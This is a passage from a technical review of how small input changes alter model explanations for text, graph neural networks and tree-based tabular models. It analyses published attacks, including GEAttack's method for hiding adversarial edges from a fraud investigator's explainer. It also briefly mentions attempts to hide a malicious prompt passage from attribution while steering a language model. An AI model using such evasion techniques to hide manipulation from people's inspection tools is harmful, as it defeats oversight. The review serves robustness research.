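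An attack also succeeds easily under this measure when it changes the top-scoring word. In the headline example, if the typo made "assembly" unrecognisable, its score might fall from 0.60 to 0. Even if the other three scores didn't change, the cosine similarity between the old and new lists would be 0.54, below the 0.6 threshold. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the misspelt word's score spreads to the other words. In either case, the attribution may correctly reflect that the classifier no longer relies on a word it doesn't recognise.

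The experiments had no random control, so it is unclear how often an ordinary typo in a random word would have the same effect. This matters more for misspellings than for synonyms, because people often make typos by accident. The result for inflections is perhaps more surprising, because these edits hardly ever changed the meaning or the predicted class but disturbed the explanation for about two sentences in five. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because integrated gradients gives the same scores each time for the same input and settings.

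### Rewording a sentence

A study of rewording should compare the explanation of a sentence with the explanation of its paraphrase. The SHAP study by Sakib and colleagues uses random synonym swaps as its "paraphrases", and its stability score compares different texts of the same class rather than a text with its paraphrase.

The score fell by between 9% and 15% in all 12 combinations of model, data set and data split. Such a consistent fall suggests that the swaps affect SHAP values, but two sentences can become less similar to each other while each keeps nearly the same explanation. The published procedure also has no step that removes texts whose predicted class changed.

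*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* comes closer to a proper test. It compares attributions for active sentences and their passive versions, such as "the storm delayed the flight" and "the flight was delayed by the storm". The researchers matched corresponding tokens and calculated the Spearman correlation between their scores for Phi-3 medium, a 14-billion-parameter model. Their own method had the highest correlation of those they compared.

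Words such as "was" and "by" have no counterpart in the active sentence, so the correlation can only cover part of the passive one. Word order also matters because a generative model reads from left to right. When it reaches "delayed" in the active sentence, it has already read "storm" but not "flight", and the reverse is true in the passive sentence. The scores are therefore likely to change somewhat even if the two sentences mean the same. The test also doesn't require the model to predict the same next token for both versions, so a low correlation wouldn't necessarily indicate fragility.

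### Rewording a prompt

For generative models, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* comes closest to the definition of fragility, because it scores an explanation only if the model's output stays the same after the prompt changes. It starts with questions about Wikipedia passages and repeats, paraphrases or reorders parts of the prompt. Most of the experiments use GPT-2. The study assigns attribution scores to whole blocks of the prompt, such as an instruction, a passage or the question, rather than to individual tokens.

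They compared attention and leave-one-out, which removes one block at a time, with a new method called RISE. For a prompt with blocks $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a next token $T$, RISE gives block $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{I(C_i;T\mid C_{-i})}{\sum_{j} I(C_j;T\mid C_{-j})},$$

where $C_{-i}$ is all the other blocks and $I$ is conditional mutual information, the amount that block $i$ adds to what the other blocks already reveal about the next token. A block that only repeats others gets a score of zero.

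Across the altered prompts, the rank correlation was 0.81 for leave-one-out, 0.68 for attention and 0.31 for RISE. Rewording and rearranging a prompt can change how a method ranks its blocks, even when the output is fixed and no attacker chooses the worst version. But a high correlation may reveal little about which passage the model used, because a method that always ranks the question first will look stable. In one example, leave-one-out gave 92% of the credit to the question, because the model can't answer without it.

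RISE's low correlation follows partly from its definition. If a prompt contains the decisive passage once, that passage can have a high score. Pasting in a second copy should in theory reduce both scores to zero, because neither copy contributes anything beyond the other. The researchers consider this desirable, since repetition shouldn't create importance. But it also makes the attribution fragile, because a harmless copy can remove the most important passage from the explanation.

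The figures also conflict with one another. A separate breakdown gives RISE correlations of 0.74 for repetition, 0.69 for paraphrase and 0.72 for reordering, far above the overall 0.31. In a test on 30 prompts, RISE and leave-one-out have identical means and standard deviations on both measures, which suggests that the program computed the same scores for both. The reported top-5 overlaps of 75% to 88% aren't very informative because a prompt may have only five or six blocks, and with six, any two top-5 lists share at least four. The study supports the general claim that block scores can change while the output doesn't, but its numbers aren't reliable enough to rank the methods.

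*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (September 2026) tests a method for finding the user turns, and the words within them, that led a chatbot to give an unsafe reply. The researchers paraphrased every user turn, left the chatbot's replies unchanged, and compared the method's results with labels of the true evidence. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the evidence and raises few false alarms. F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole turns but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for words, so paraphrasing made the responsible turn considerably harder to find. These scores measure agreement with the labels, not with the attributions made before paraphrasing. Because the replies were fixed, the test also doesn't show whether the chatbot would have answered the paraphrased turns in the same way.

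Two older studies give examples instead of averages. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) shows heatmaps for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that change noticeably after small changes to a prompt, but this counts as fragility only if the answer stays the same. *E-Bench* (2024) shows that in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, attention from "address" to "regular expression" almost disappeared when that term was replaced with "regex". The researchers picked cases in which typos or rewording had made the response much worse, so these examples show how the model fails, not how an explanation changes when the prediction stays the same.

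### Attacks on large generative models

None of these tests on generative models searches for the wording that changes the attribution most. No published attack appears to do so for the token attributions of a large generative model while keeping its output the same. In the nearest equivalent, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that it was difficult to hide a malicious passage from an attribution method while still steering the model's output. That is only weak evidence that it would be difficult to change an explanation without having to control the output, which is an easier task.

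The amount of computation may be one reason for the gap. For a 500-word prompt in which up to 10% of the words can be changed, the search by Ivankay and colleagues would need 500 attributions to rank the words and up to 750 to test replacements. Many methods for generative models explain one output token at a time, so a 20-token answer would raise the total to up to 25,000. An attacker would also have to decide whether an unchanged prediction means the same next token, the same full answer or an answer with the same meaning.

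Typos would be a practical first test. In *LiteToken*, misspellings aimed at rare fragments lowered performance by only 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen-3-32B, two of Alibaba's language models. If most answers stay the same after such edits, researchers could measure how much the attributions for those answers change, first with random typos and then with typos found by a search.

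## How do edge changes alter explanations of graph neural networks?

A graph neural network (GNN) makes its predictions by message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features, which might encode the words in a scientific paper or the type of an atom. In every layer, each node collects its neighbours' numbers, combines them by a sum, average or maximum, and transforms the result with learned weights. After two layers, a node's numbers depend on all the nodes within two steps of it, and the network uses these numbers to predict the node's class. To classify a whole graph, the network first combines the numbers of all the graph's nodes.

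The attacks described below all target the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design from 2017. It multiplies the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours. A new edge therefore weakens the existing messages to and from the nodes it connects. If a node with three neighbours gains a fourth, $d+1$ rises from 4 to 5, and every message it already exchanged with its neighbours becomes about 11% weaker. This can change the importance ranking of edges that the attacker never touched, if they were nearly equal in importance.

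### How an explainer chooses its subgraph

GNNExplainer (2019) gives every edge $e$ a mask value $m_e$ between 0 and 1 and weakens the messages along the edge accordingly. It then adjusts the values by gradient descent until the masked graph $G_M$ gives the predicted class $y$ a high probability with as few edges as possible. Leaving out the weights on the separate terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(M)=-\log P(y\mid G_M)+\sum_e\big[m_e+H(m_e)\big],\qquad H(m)=-m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m).$$

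The entropy term $H$ pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Li, Pang and colleagues print it with the opposite sign in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, probably by mistake, since that sign would favour values in between. The $k$ edges with the highest values form the explanatory subgraph, and the user chooses $k$.

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction. PGExplainer (2020) trains a separate network on many predictions so that it can output masks for new ones. GSAT (2022) also trains a network to produce masks, but its penalty keeps each mask value close to a preset number.

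Other explainers work without learning a mask. Gradient methods rate an edge by how quickly the class score changes with the edge's weight. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's behaviour, as LIME does for text, and GraphSVX estimates Shapley values this way. SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs.

The edges in an explanatory subgraph are not ranked, so the natural measure of change is the share of edges missing from the new subgraph, which is one minus the top-$k$ overlap. If two of an explanation's five edges drop out, it has changed by 40%.

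### Two attacks on edge-mask explainers

Li, Pang and colleagues assume what they call limited knowledge, where the attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the edges the explainer returned, but not the edges' mask values or the explainer's internal parameters. However, both of their attacks take gradients of the explainer's loss, which contains the GNN's prediction, so the attacker also needs gradients from the GNN or from a good substitute.

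The attacker wants to maximise the number of original explanatory edges, $E_S$, that are missing from the new explanatory edges, $\tilde E_S$. The altered graph must still contain all of $E_S$ and meet the conditions on edge flips, degrees and the predicted class. A count of edges has no useful gradient, so Li, Pang and colleagues instead minimise the total mask value that the explainer gives to $E_S$ in the altered graph. This would be the same as maximising the count if the mask values were exactly 0 or 1.

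**The loss-based attack** learns one mask for existing edges and another for pairs of nodes with no edge, while holding the mask values of $E_S$ at 0.7. For existing edges, it minimises the explainer's loss, which gives high values to the edges that most support the prediction and makes them candidates for deletion. For missing edges, it maximises the loss, which gives high values to the additions that would most disturb the explainer.

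An attacker using this method aims to lower the mask values of the explanatory edges, but Li, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a large change in the loss doesn't necessarily lower them.

**The deduction-based attack** predicts what the explainer will learn. The explainer updates its mask by repeatedly subtracting $r$ times the gradient of the loss, where $r$ is the learning rate, so the final mask values equal the initial ones minus the sum of all these steps. The attacker can't observe the steps, so the attack assumes that all the explanatory edges share a single mask value that starts at 0 and rises to some final value. The total mask value on $E_S$ is then approximately

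$$-\frac{r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L(M)\big|_{m_{E_S}=\beta_i}-\mathcal L(M)\big|_{m_{E_S}=0}\Big],$$

where the $N=4$ values of $\beta_i$ are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The bracket is the change in the explainer's loss when the explanatory edges are switched on. If switching them on lowers the loss a lot, the explainer will give them high values. The attack therefore deletes edges that make the explanatory edges useful and adds edges that make them less useful.

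The derivation replaces a sum over the explainer's steps with an integral over mask values. This is accurate only if the mask value rises by about the same amount at every step, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The formula is better seen as a plausible heuristic, supported by its better results in the experiments.

As described earlier, both attacks then try every split of the budget between additions and deletions and keep the most damaging graph.

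### How much of the explanation changed

The experiments cover 520 nodes and graphs that the GCN classified correctly, drawn from six data sets. Three data sets are synthetic. BA House is a random network with small house-shaped patterns attached, BA Community joins two such networks, and Tree Cycle attaches six-node rings to a binary tree. The other three are the Amazon product network, the MUTAG molecules and the Reddit discussion graphs. The table gives the share of explanatory edges that changed after random flips and after the deduction-based attack.

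| Data set | Flips | Edges in explanation | GNNExplainer: random / attack | PGExplainer: random / attack | GSAT: random / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA House | 5 | 6 | 5% / 20% | 17% / 42% | 34% / 51% |
| BA Community | 10 | 28 | 17% / 30% | 11% / 25% | 14% / 46% |
| Tree Cycle | 2 | 6 | 23% / 64% | 5% / 48% | 9% / 48% |
| Amazon products | 10 | 25 | 21% / 42% | 8% / 36% | 12% / 32% |
| MUTAG | 2 | 5 | 35% / 65% | 45% / 65% | 26% / 70% |
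| Reddit | 2 | 10 | 33% / 48% | 30% / 43% | 27% / 57% |

The paper's introduction says that changing two edges can make an explanation 70% different. That figure is for GSAT on MUTAG, measured on 40 molecules with five explanatory edges each. On average, the attack replaced about 3.5 of the five edges and random flips replaced 1.3. Over all 18 combinations, the attack changed 46% of the explanatory edges and random flips changed 21%, a little under half as many.

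Some of this change may come from added edges displacing original ones, because the explanation has a fixed size. Two added edges could change a five-edge explanation by 40% even if the explainer's ranking of the original edges did not change. On BA House, five added edges could displace five of the explanation's six edges, or 83%, and the attack never changed more than 51%. Displacement alone could account for seven of the 18 results. In the other 11, including all of those for Tree Cycle, MUTAG and Reddit, the attack changed more edges than its additions could have displaced, so the explainer's ranking of the original edges must also have changed.

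Li, Pang and colleagues also tried an attack called kill-hot, which has access to the full mask and deletes the highest-valued edges outside the explanation. It changed 21% of explanatory edges on average, the same as random flips. This isn't surprising, since it deletes the edges most likely to replace the original ones in the explanation. The loss-based attack averaged 42%, so most of the gain over random flips comes from searching with the explainer's loss, and simulating the explainer's learning adds a few points.

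To measure noise, Li, Pang and colleagues explained each unaltered graph once and then reran the explainer five times. For GNNExplainer, the reruns differed from the first explanation in 2% of edges on MUTAG, 12% on BA Community and on Tree Cycle, and 18% on Reddit. The researchers call the inconsistency marginal, but on Reddit it is more than a third of the 48% that the attack achieved. The attack also keeps the most different of several explanations (up to three for a budget of two flips, up to 11 for a budget of ten), so noise can raise its score more than it would raise the score of a single random draw, as happened with LIME.

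PGExplainer and GSAT gave identical explanations in every rerun, which makes their results easier to interpret. However, the reruns probably used the same trained explainer each time, and retraining PGExplainer from a different starting point could give different explanations.

The average probability of the predicted class changed by less than 0.025 in 15 of the 18 combinations. The largest changes were a fall of 0.058 and a rise of 0.050. Confidence changed less than in many of the text attacks. But these are averages of signed changes, so rises on some graphs may cancel out falls on others.

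### Transfer to other explainers

Li, Pang and colleagues then gave the altered graphs to four explainers of other types. SA uses gradients, CAM traces the class score back to the nodes, GraphSVX is a surrogate method, and GEM trains a model to generate explanations. The table shows the explainers' average results over the six data sets.

| Explainer | Random flips | Deduction-based attack |
|---|---|---|
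| SA | 16% | 46% |
| GEM | 16% | 40% |
| CAM | 15% | 38% |
| GraphSVX | 16% | 36% |

Li, Pang and colleagues claim in their introduction that two perturbed edges change 50% of the explanatory edges of a surrogate-based explainer. The only matching figure is 49.7% for GraphSVX on BA Community, where the default budget is ten flips. On the three data sets with a budget of two flips, the figures for GraphSVX are 26%, 35% and 37%, against 12% to 19% for random flips. They also don't say which of the three edge-mask explainers they used to build the altered graphs.

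On average, transferred graphs disturbed SA as much as the direct attacks disturbed their target explainers. SA computes gradients and learns no mask, so an attack that exploited a quirk of one explainer's mask learning should be much weaker against it. The altered edges therefore probably change how the GNN itself uses a node's neighbourhood, which changes the output of several explainers.

In another test, the attacker didn't know the explainer's loss and instead used a generic one that combined the prediction loss with a penalty on mask size. This changed 35% of edges on average, compared with 46% when the attacker knew the loss. The attack also runs quickly. On a laptop without a graphics processor, it took between 2.5 seconds for a Reddit graph and two and a half minutes for a product in the Amazon network.

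### GXAttack

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem with an attacker who knows everything about the GNN and the explainer. Its attack, GXAttack, targets PGExplainer, partly because PGExplainer's output is differentiable and partly because an earlier comparison found it the least unstable of several explainers.

Let $\tilde P_{ij}$ be the probability that the attacker flips the pair of nodes $i$ and $j$. These probabilities replace the yes-or-no choices, and the search maximises

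$$\sum_c P(c\mid G)\log P(c\mid\hat G)+\beta\Big(1-\cos(M,\hat M)\Big),\qquad \sum_{i,j}\tilde P_{ij}\le B,$$

where $\hat G$ is the altered graph, $M$ and $\hat M$ are the edge scores before and after, and $B$ is the budget. The first term is highest when every class keeps its old probability, so it discourages a loss of confidence as well as a change of class. The second term rewards edge scores that point in a different direction from the original ones.

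The program takes 100 gradient steps. After each one, it moves the probabilities back into the range from 0 to 1 and scales them down if the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. It then samples flips from the final probabilities and keeps a sample that stays within the budget.

The attacks by Li, Pang and colleagues discard any graph whose predicted class changes. GXAttack only penalises such changes, so some could remain, but in practice at most 0.2% of nodes changed class.

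Li, Geisler and colleagues used a program to generate seven graphs of 59 to 1,018 nodes and plant small patterns, either houses or circles, in them. These patterns determine the correct explanation. Accuracy is the Jaccard index between the planted edges and the quarter of edges that PGExplainer scores highest. The more an attack lowers this accuracy, the more successful it is. The table gives averages over five trials.

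| Graph | Nodes | Accuracy before | After GXAttack | After 15 random flips | Flips by GXAttack | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 59 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| Syn2 | 299 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| Syn3 | 521 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 6.7 | 0.16 |
| Syn4 | 511 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 5.9 | 0.15 |
| Syn5 | 489 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 6.6 | 0.14 |
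| Syn6 | 492 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| Syn7 | 1,018 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 7.0 | 0.15 |

GXAttack reduced the explainer's accuracy by 27% to 42%. It flipped only a few node pairs, but this was more than the number of neighbours a typical target node has, since the average node in these graphs has 2.6 to 3.9 edges. The predicted class hardly ever changed, but its probability moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average. Nodes with many neighbours and nodes that the GNN classified with a probability above 0.9 were harder to attack.

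The random control's 15 edge flips had almost no effect, but they could land anywhere in the graph. Suppose ten nodes in the 521-node graph lie within two steps of the target. A random pair then includes one of them about 4% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 15 flips would matter. The control therefore mostly tests changes to parts of the graph that the GNN doesn't use for the prediction.

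The second control rewired 16 edges close to the target node. It lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.60, far more than the attack did, but Li, Geisler and colleagues rule it out because it also changed the predicted class of 16% to 27% of nodes. A separate accuracy figure for the 73% to 84% of nodes that kept their class would have been the most useful comparison in the study. An even fairer control would make three to seven random edge flips near the target and discard any that change the class.

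The drop in accuracy has another possible cause. Unlike the attacks by Li, Pang and colleagues, GXAttack has no rule protecting explanatory edges, so it may delete the planted edges themselves, which lowers accuracy even if the explainer works perfectly. Added edges can also lower accuracy, because the top quarter of a larger neighbourhood contains more edges that aren't part of the planted pattern.

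The paper's transfer test contains evidence of this. Li, Geisler and colleagues included an explainer that picks edges at random, which no attack can mislead. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each of three explainers lost on the graphs built to attack PGExplainer.

| Graph | Random explainer | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 21% | 30% | 25% |
| Syn2 | 44% | 46% | 44% |
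| Syn3 | 24% | 37% | 37% |
| Syn4 | 27% | 34% | 36% |
| Syn5 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| Syn6 | 35% | 32% | 52% |

The random explainer lost 29% of its accuracy on average and PGExplainer lost 36%. Much of the measured drop therefore seems to come from the altered graph and how the index is calculated. These are single runs, and the random explainer's accuracy started low (0.12 to 0.18), so its percentages are noisy. But it lost accuracy on all six graphs, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

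In the transfer test, GradCAM and GNN-LRP lost about as much accuracy as GNNExplainer did. Li, Geisler and colleagues set aside integrated gradients and PGMExplainer, a surrogate method, because both were less accurate than random guessing on most of the unaltered graphs.

The results differ when measured by cosine similarity between the old and new explanations instead of by accuracy. On six of the seven graphs, similarity was lower after random flips than after the attack, even though the attack tries to maximise cosine distance. On Syn2, it was 0.945 after random flips and 0.975 after the attack. Random flips used two to five times as many changes, which may explain part of this. Li, Geisler and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is a poor guide to an attack's success, so they use only graphs with known explanations. But fragility concerns how much an explanation changes, and accuracy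 can fall when the explanation changes little or stay level when it changes completely.

Puzzlingly, the attack performed almost equally well for every $\beta$ from 0.000001 to 10. A tiny $\beta$ leaves almost nothing in the objective but the term that keeps the prediction the same, so a search that depended on the explanation term should have become much weaker. The program may rescale its gradients at each step, which could explain the result. If it doesn't, the result suggests that the explanation term contributes little. Running the search for 300 steps instead of 100 did increase the loss of accuracy on Syn2, from 0.27 to 0.36.

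### Attacks that change the prediction and hide the cause

An attacker may instead want the GNN to make a mistake without anyone finding out why. A bank investigator, for example, could run GNNExplainer on a strange fraud prediction to find the connections responsible. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) first tested whether GNNExplainer can find edges added by an attacker. They used Nettack, an existing attack, to add edges meant to change the predicted class of nodes in two citation networks, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. GNNExplainer tended to rank the added edges among the most important, especially for nodes with few neighbours.

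Their own attack, GEAttack, tries to prevent this. For a target node $i$ and a wrong class $\hat y$, it minimises

$$-\log P(\hat y\mid \hat A)+\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}M^{T}[i,j]\,B[i,j].$$

Here $\hat A$ is the altered graph, $M^T$ is the mask that GNNExplainer would learn in $T$ steps, and $B[i,j]$ is 0 for edges of the original graph and 1 for all other pairs. The first term pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. The second keeps the mask values of the added edges low, so that these edges stay out of the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

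The attacker can only add edges. The attack's inner loop imitates GNNExplainer's gradient descent, and its outer loop differentiates through all those steps to find the single best edge to add. The attack repeats this until it has added as many edges as the target node originally had.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on a two-layer GCN, using 40 target nodes in each of three networks. They used NDCG, a measure from web search that is high when the relevant items come first, to score how high GNNExplainer ranked the added edges. A lower score is better for the attacker. "Success" is the share of target nodes that the GNN assigned to the chosen wrong class.

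| Attack | Citeseer: success | Citeseer: NDCG | Cora: success | Cora: NDCG | ACM: success | ACM: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 54% | 39 | 63% | 34 | 64% | 37 |
| Gradient attack on the prediction | 100% | 47 | 100% | 43 | 100% | 38 |
| Nettack | 99% | 38 | 100% | 36 | 98% | 47 |
| GEAttack | 100% | 36 | 100% | 36 | 100% | 24 |

GEAttack hid its edges clearly better than the other attacks only on ACM. It beat Nettack by two points on Citeseer and one point on Cora, but results varied by three to five points between runs. On Citeseer, 64% of the edges it added appeared in GNNExplainer's subgraph, compared with 75% for the gradient attack, so an investigator would still find most of them. The high success rates are also partly due to the choice of targets, since the evaluation used nodes that the model had already misclassified under a simpler attack.

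Against PGExplainer on Citeseer, GEAttack's NDCG was 16, compared with 23 for the gradient attack and 15 for random edges. Hiding the edges can also make the attack less successful. On Cora, its success rate stayed at 100% with $\lambda=20$ but fell to 95% with $\lambda=50$.

These results aren't evidence of fragility, because the predicted class changes and the explanation ought to change with it. (Li, Pang and colleagues describe GEAttack as placing the added edges inside the explanatory subgraph, which is the reverse of its aim.) But they do test the explainer more clearly. When an added edge has caused the wrong prediction, a correct explanation should include that edge, so an explainer that omits it has failed. If the prediction stays the same, we usually have no such edge to check for, and a changed explanation may be just as good as the old one.

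### Node features, larger graphs and recent work

The attacks above alter only edges. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how altered node features could also change an explanation. Suppose a one-layer GNN adds up the features of a node's four neighbours and uses the first number in the sum as the class score. The neighbours' features are (2, 1), (1, −1), (0, 3) and (0, −3), which add up to (3, 0). A gradient explainer scores each neighbour by the size of its contribution, which gives 2, 1, 0 and 0, so neighbours 1 and 2 rank highest.

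Rotating the features of neighbours 3 and 4 to (3, 0) and (−3, 0) leaves the sum at (3, 0), so the probability of every class is unchanged. But the scores become 2, 1, 3 and 3, which makes neighbours 3 and 4 the top two. A quarter turn is a large change, but a turn of 30 degrees is enough to raise the scores of neighbours 3 and 4 to 1.5 and push neighbour 2 out of the top two.

The example keeps the whole output fixed, which none of the attacks on edges do. The explanation changes because the gradient method scores neighbours one at a time and doesn't account for two of them cancelling out. Liu and colleagues propose searching for the small subgraph that best reproduces the GNN's output. Here, that search would return neighbours 1 and 2 both times, since their features alone add up to (3, 0). Because the example is constructed, we can't infer from it how often neighbours in real graphs nearly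 cancel out.

Graph size limits these experiments in two ways. GXAttack stores one number for every pair of nodes, which is about a million numbers for the largest graph that Li, Geisler and colleagues used and would be a trillion for a graph of a million nodes. They name an existing method that would avoid this by sampling pairs, but didn't test it. They also left out larger synthetic graphs because most explainers scored below 0.3 on them, and there is little point in attacking an explanation that is already mostly wrong. Li, Pang and colleagues avoid the size problem in the Amazon network by working only on the part of the graph within two or three steps of the target node.

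*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) addresses the vulnerability of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with an explainer that has a guaranteed limit on how much its output can change when a bounded number of edges change. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack methods to produce counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction. Counterfactual explainers have mostly looked for edges to delete, while attacks on predictions often add edges. GNNExplainer selects a subgraph of the existing graph, so its explanations cannot show that a prediction depends on the absence of an edge.

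## How do small feature changes alter attributions in tabular models?

The graph attacks all used a neural network's gradients, but the strongest classifiers for tabular data are often ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Baniecki and Biecek note that people usually explain tabular predictions with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which vary the input and measure how the output changes, and reserve gradient methods for neural networks that process images and text. How a tabular attribution responds to a small change therefore depends first on the kind of model being explained.

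### Smooth models drift and trees jump

In a linear model, a column's SHAP value is the column's weight times the difference between the row's value and the average value in the background data. If a loan applicant's income rises by 100 dollars, the SHAP value for income changes by 100 times the weight, and the other SHAP values stay the same. A neural network combines columns, so a change in one can also change the SHAP values of others, but a smaller change in the row generally produces a smaller change in the SHAP values.

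A decision tree works differently because it only compares columns with thresholds. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 50 or $x_2$ exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. If each condition holds for half of the background rows, independently of the other, the average prediction is 0.75.

For the row (51, 3), the prediction is 1, so the two SHAP values must add up to 0.25. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, and revealing $x_2$ then adds nothing. Revealing $x_2$ first lowers the expected prediction to 0.5, because 3 fails the test and only $x_1$ can still produce a 1. Revealing $x_1$ then adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a value of $(0.25+0.5)/2=0.375$ and $x_2$ a value of $(0-0.25)/2=-0.125$.

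| Row | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (51, 3) | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| (51, 4) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (50, 4) | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |

Raising $x_2$ by one makes the two columns equally important, and then lowering $x_1$ by one reverses their original ranking. The output is exactly 1 for all three rows, so a loss of confidence can't explain the change, although it could for some of the word swaps. Much larger changes may have no effect. For example, the row (90, 1) has the same SHAP values as (51, 3) because the two rows are on the same side of each threshold.

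A row's SHAP values can change even when the row stays in the same leaf of the tree. If the tree tests $x_1$ first, a row with $x_1=51$ reaches its prediction without any test of $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 4 still changes both SHAP values, because they also average over cases in which $x_1$ is hidden and the prediction depends on $x_2$.

The thresholds of any tree divide the possible rows into a grid of boxes, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the quantities behind the SHAP values are constant inside each box. The proof covers both SHAP values computed with background rows and the original version of TreeSHAP, which uses the number of training rows in each branch. An attacker who moves a row within its box therefore leaves its SHAP values unchanged, however far the row moves.

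A smooth model can reach the same end points gradually. Replace the two tests with S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, write $a$ and $b$ for their values, and let the model predict $a+b-ab$. If $a$ and $b$ still average one half in the background data, a row with $a=1$ has the SHAP values

$$\phi_1=0.375-0.25\,b,\qquad \phi_2=0.25\,b-0.125 .$$

As $b$ rises from 0 to 1, the values move steadily from those of (51, 3) to those of (51, 4). An attacker can follow the gradient, which isn't possible in the tree.

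Large ensembles fall between these two cases. An XGBoost model with 200 trees of depth 6 can have up to 12,600 thresholds. Each tree contributes little to the total, so its jumps are small, and many small jumps can look like gradual change.

LIME can add its own thresholds. By default, it divides each numerical column into quartiles and scores the row's quartile instead of its exact value. If one boundary is at age 37, LIME explains a different feature for a 38-year-old than for a 37-year-old, even if the classifier is smooth.

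### SHAP drift in security classifiers

The broadest recent experiment is by Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on four security data sets covering phishing websites and three kinds of network traffic. For two of these data sets, they also trained a small neural network. They allowed every column to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations and measured how much the SHAP values changed.

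Their attacks, however, are designed to make the classifier wrong, not to change the explanation. The average drift covers all 256 test rows in each sample, whether or not the predicted class changed, so judging how much of it counts as fragility requires knowing how often the attack succeeded.

For their main drift results, Rajhans and Khawarey used ZOO, which estimates a gradient by changing one column slightly and comparing the outputs. ZOO fails against XGBoost because a slight change usually doesn't cross a threshold, so the output stays the same. They describe the changes ZOO then makes to the rows as effectively random noise. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered rows, the average accuracy over ten attack strengths from 0 to 0.3, and their Explainability Stability Index (ESI).

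| Data set | Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under ZOO | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.159 |
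| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.056 |

XGBoost kept almost all its accuracy on three of the four data sets, so nearly all of its altered rows there must have kept their predicted class. The random forest misclassified about a third of the rows, on average, on the last two data sets, so the drift in its attributions reflects both fragile explanations and explanations of new predictions. The XGBoost results are therefore the closest this study comes to testing fragility, and they also happen to serve as a random control.

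A low ESI is supposed to indicate unstable explanations, and Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than the random forest's. But the index doesn't measure how much the explanations changed. With $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ for the average drift at attack strength $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

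ESI is divided by the drift at full strength, so it doesn't show how large the drift is. If the drift grows linearly, ESI is 0.5 whether the SHAP values end up moving by 1% or by 100%. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index is relative and that two models with very different drift can have similar values.

The index does show how early the drift happens. If the drift reaches its final size at the first of the nine steps and then stays level, the numerical integral gives an ESI of $1/18=0.056$. XGBoost on HIKARI-2021 has this ESI, so changes of 0.033 standard deviations probably moved its SHAP values about as much as changes nine times larger did.

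Jumps at thresholds could produce this pattern if many values lie very close to a threshold. A column that holds only 0 and 1 could have its threshold at 0.5, where changing 1 to 0.99 does nothing, or at 1, where that change has the same effect as changing 1 to 0. Skewed columns are another possible cause. If most connections transfer less than 1,000 bytes but a few huge downloads raise the standard deviation to a million bytes, then a step of 0.033 standard deviations adds 33,000 bytes, which may cross every threshold that matters for an ordinary connection.

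Many of the altered rows are also impossible. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the 48 phishing columns as binary or ternary, although they also say that the drift concentrates in columns with a wide range of values. In a column of zeros and ones, the two values are at least two standard deviations apart, so a change of 0.3 can only produce a fraction. Rounding to the nearest valid value would restore the original row and its explanation. In network records, byte and packet counts constrain each other, but the attacks change them independently, which Rajhans and Khawarey list as a limitation. This breaks the interdependency condition that He and colleagues set for tables.

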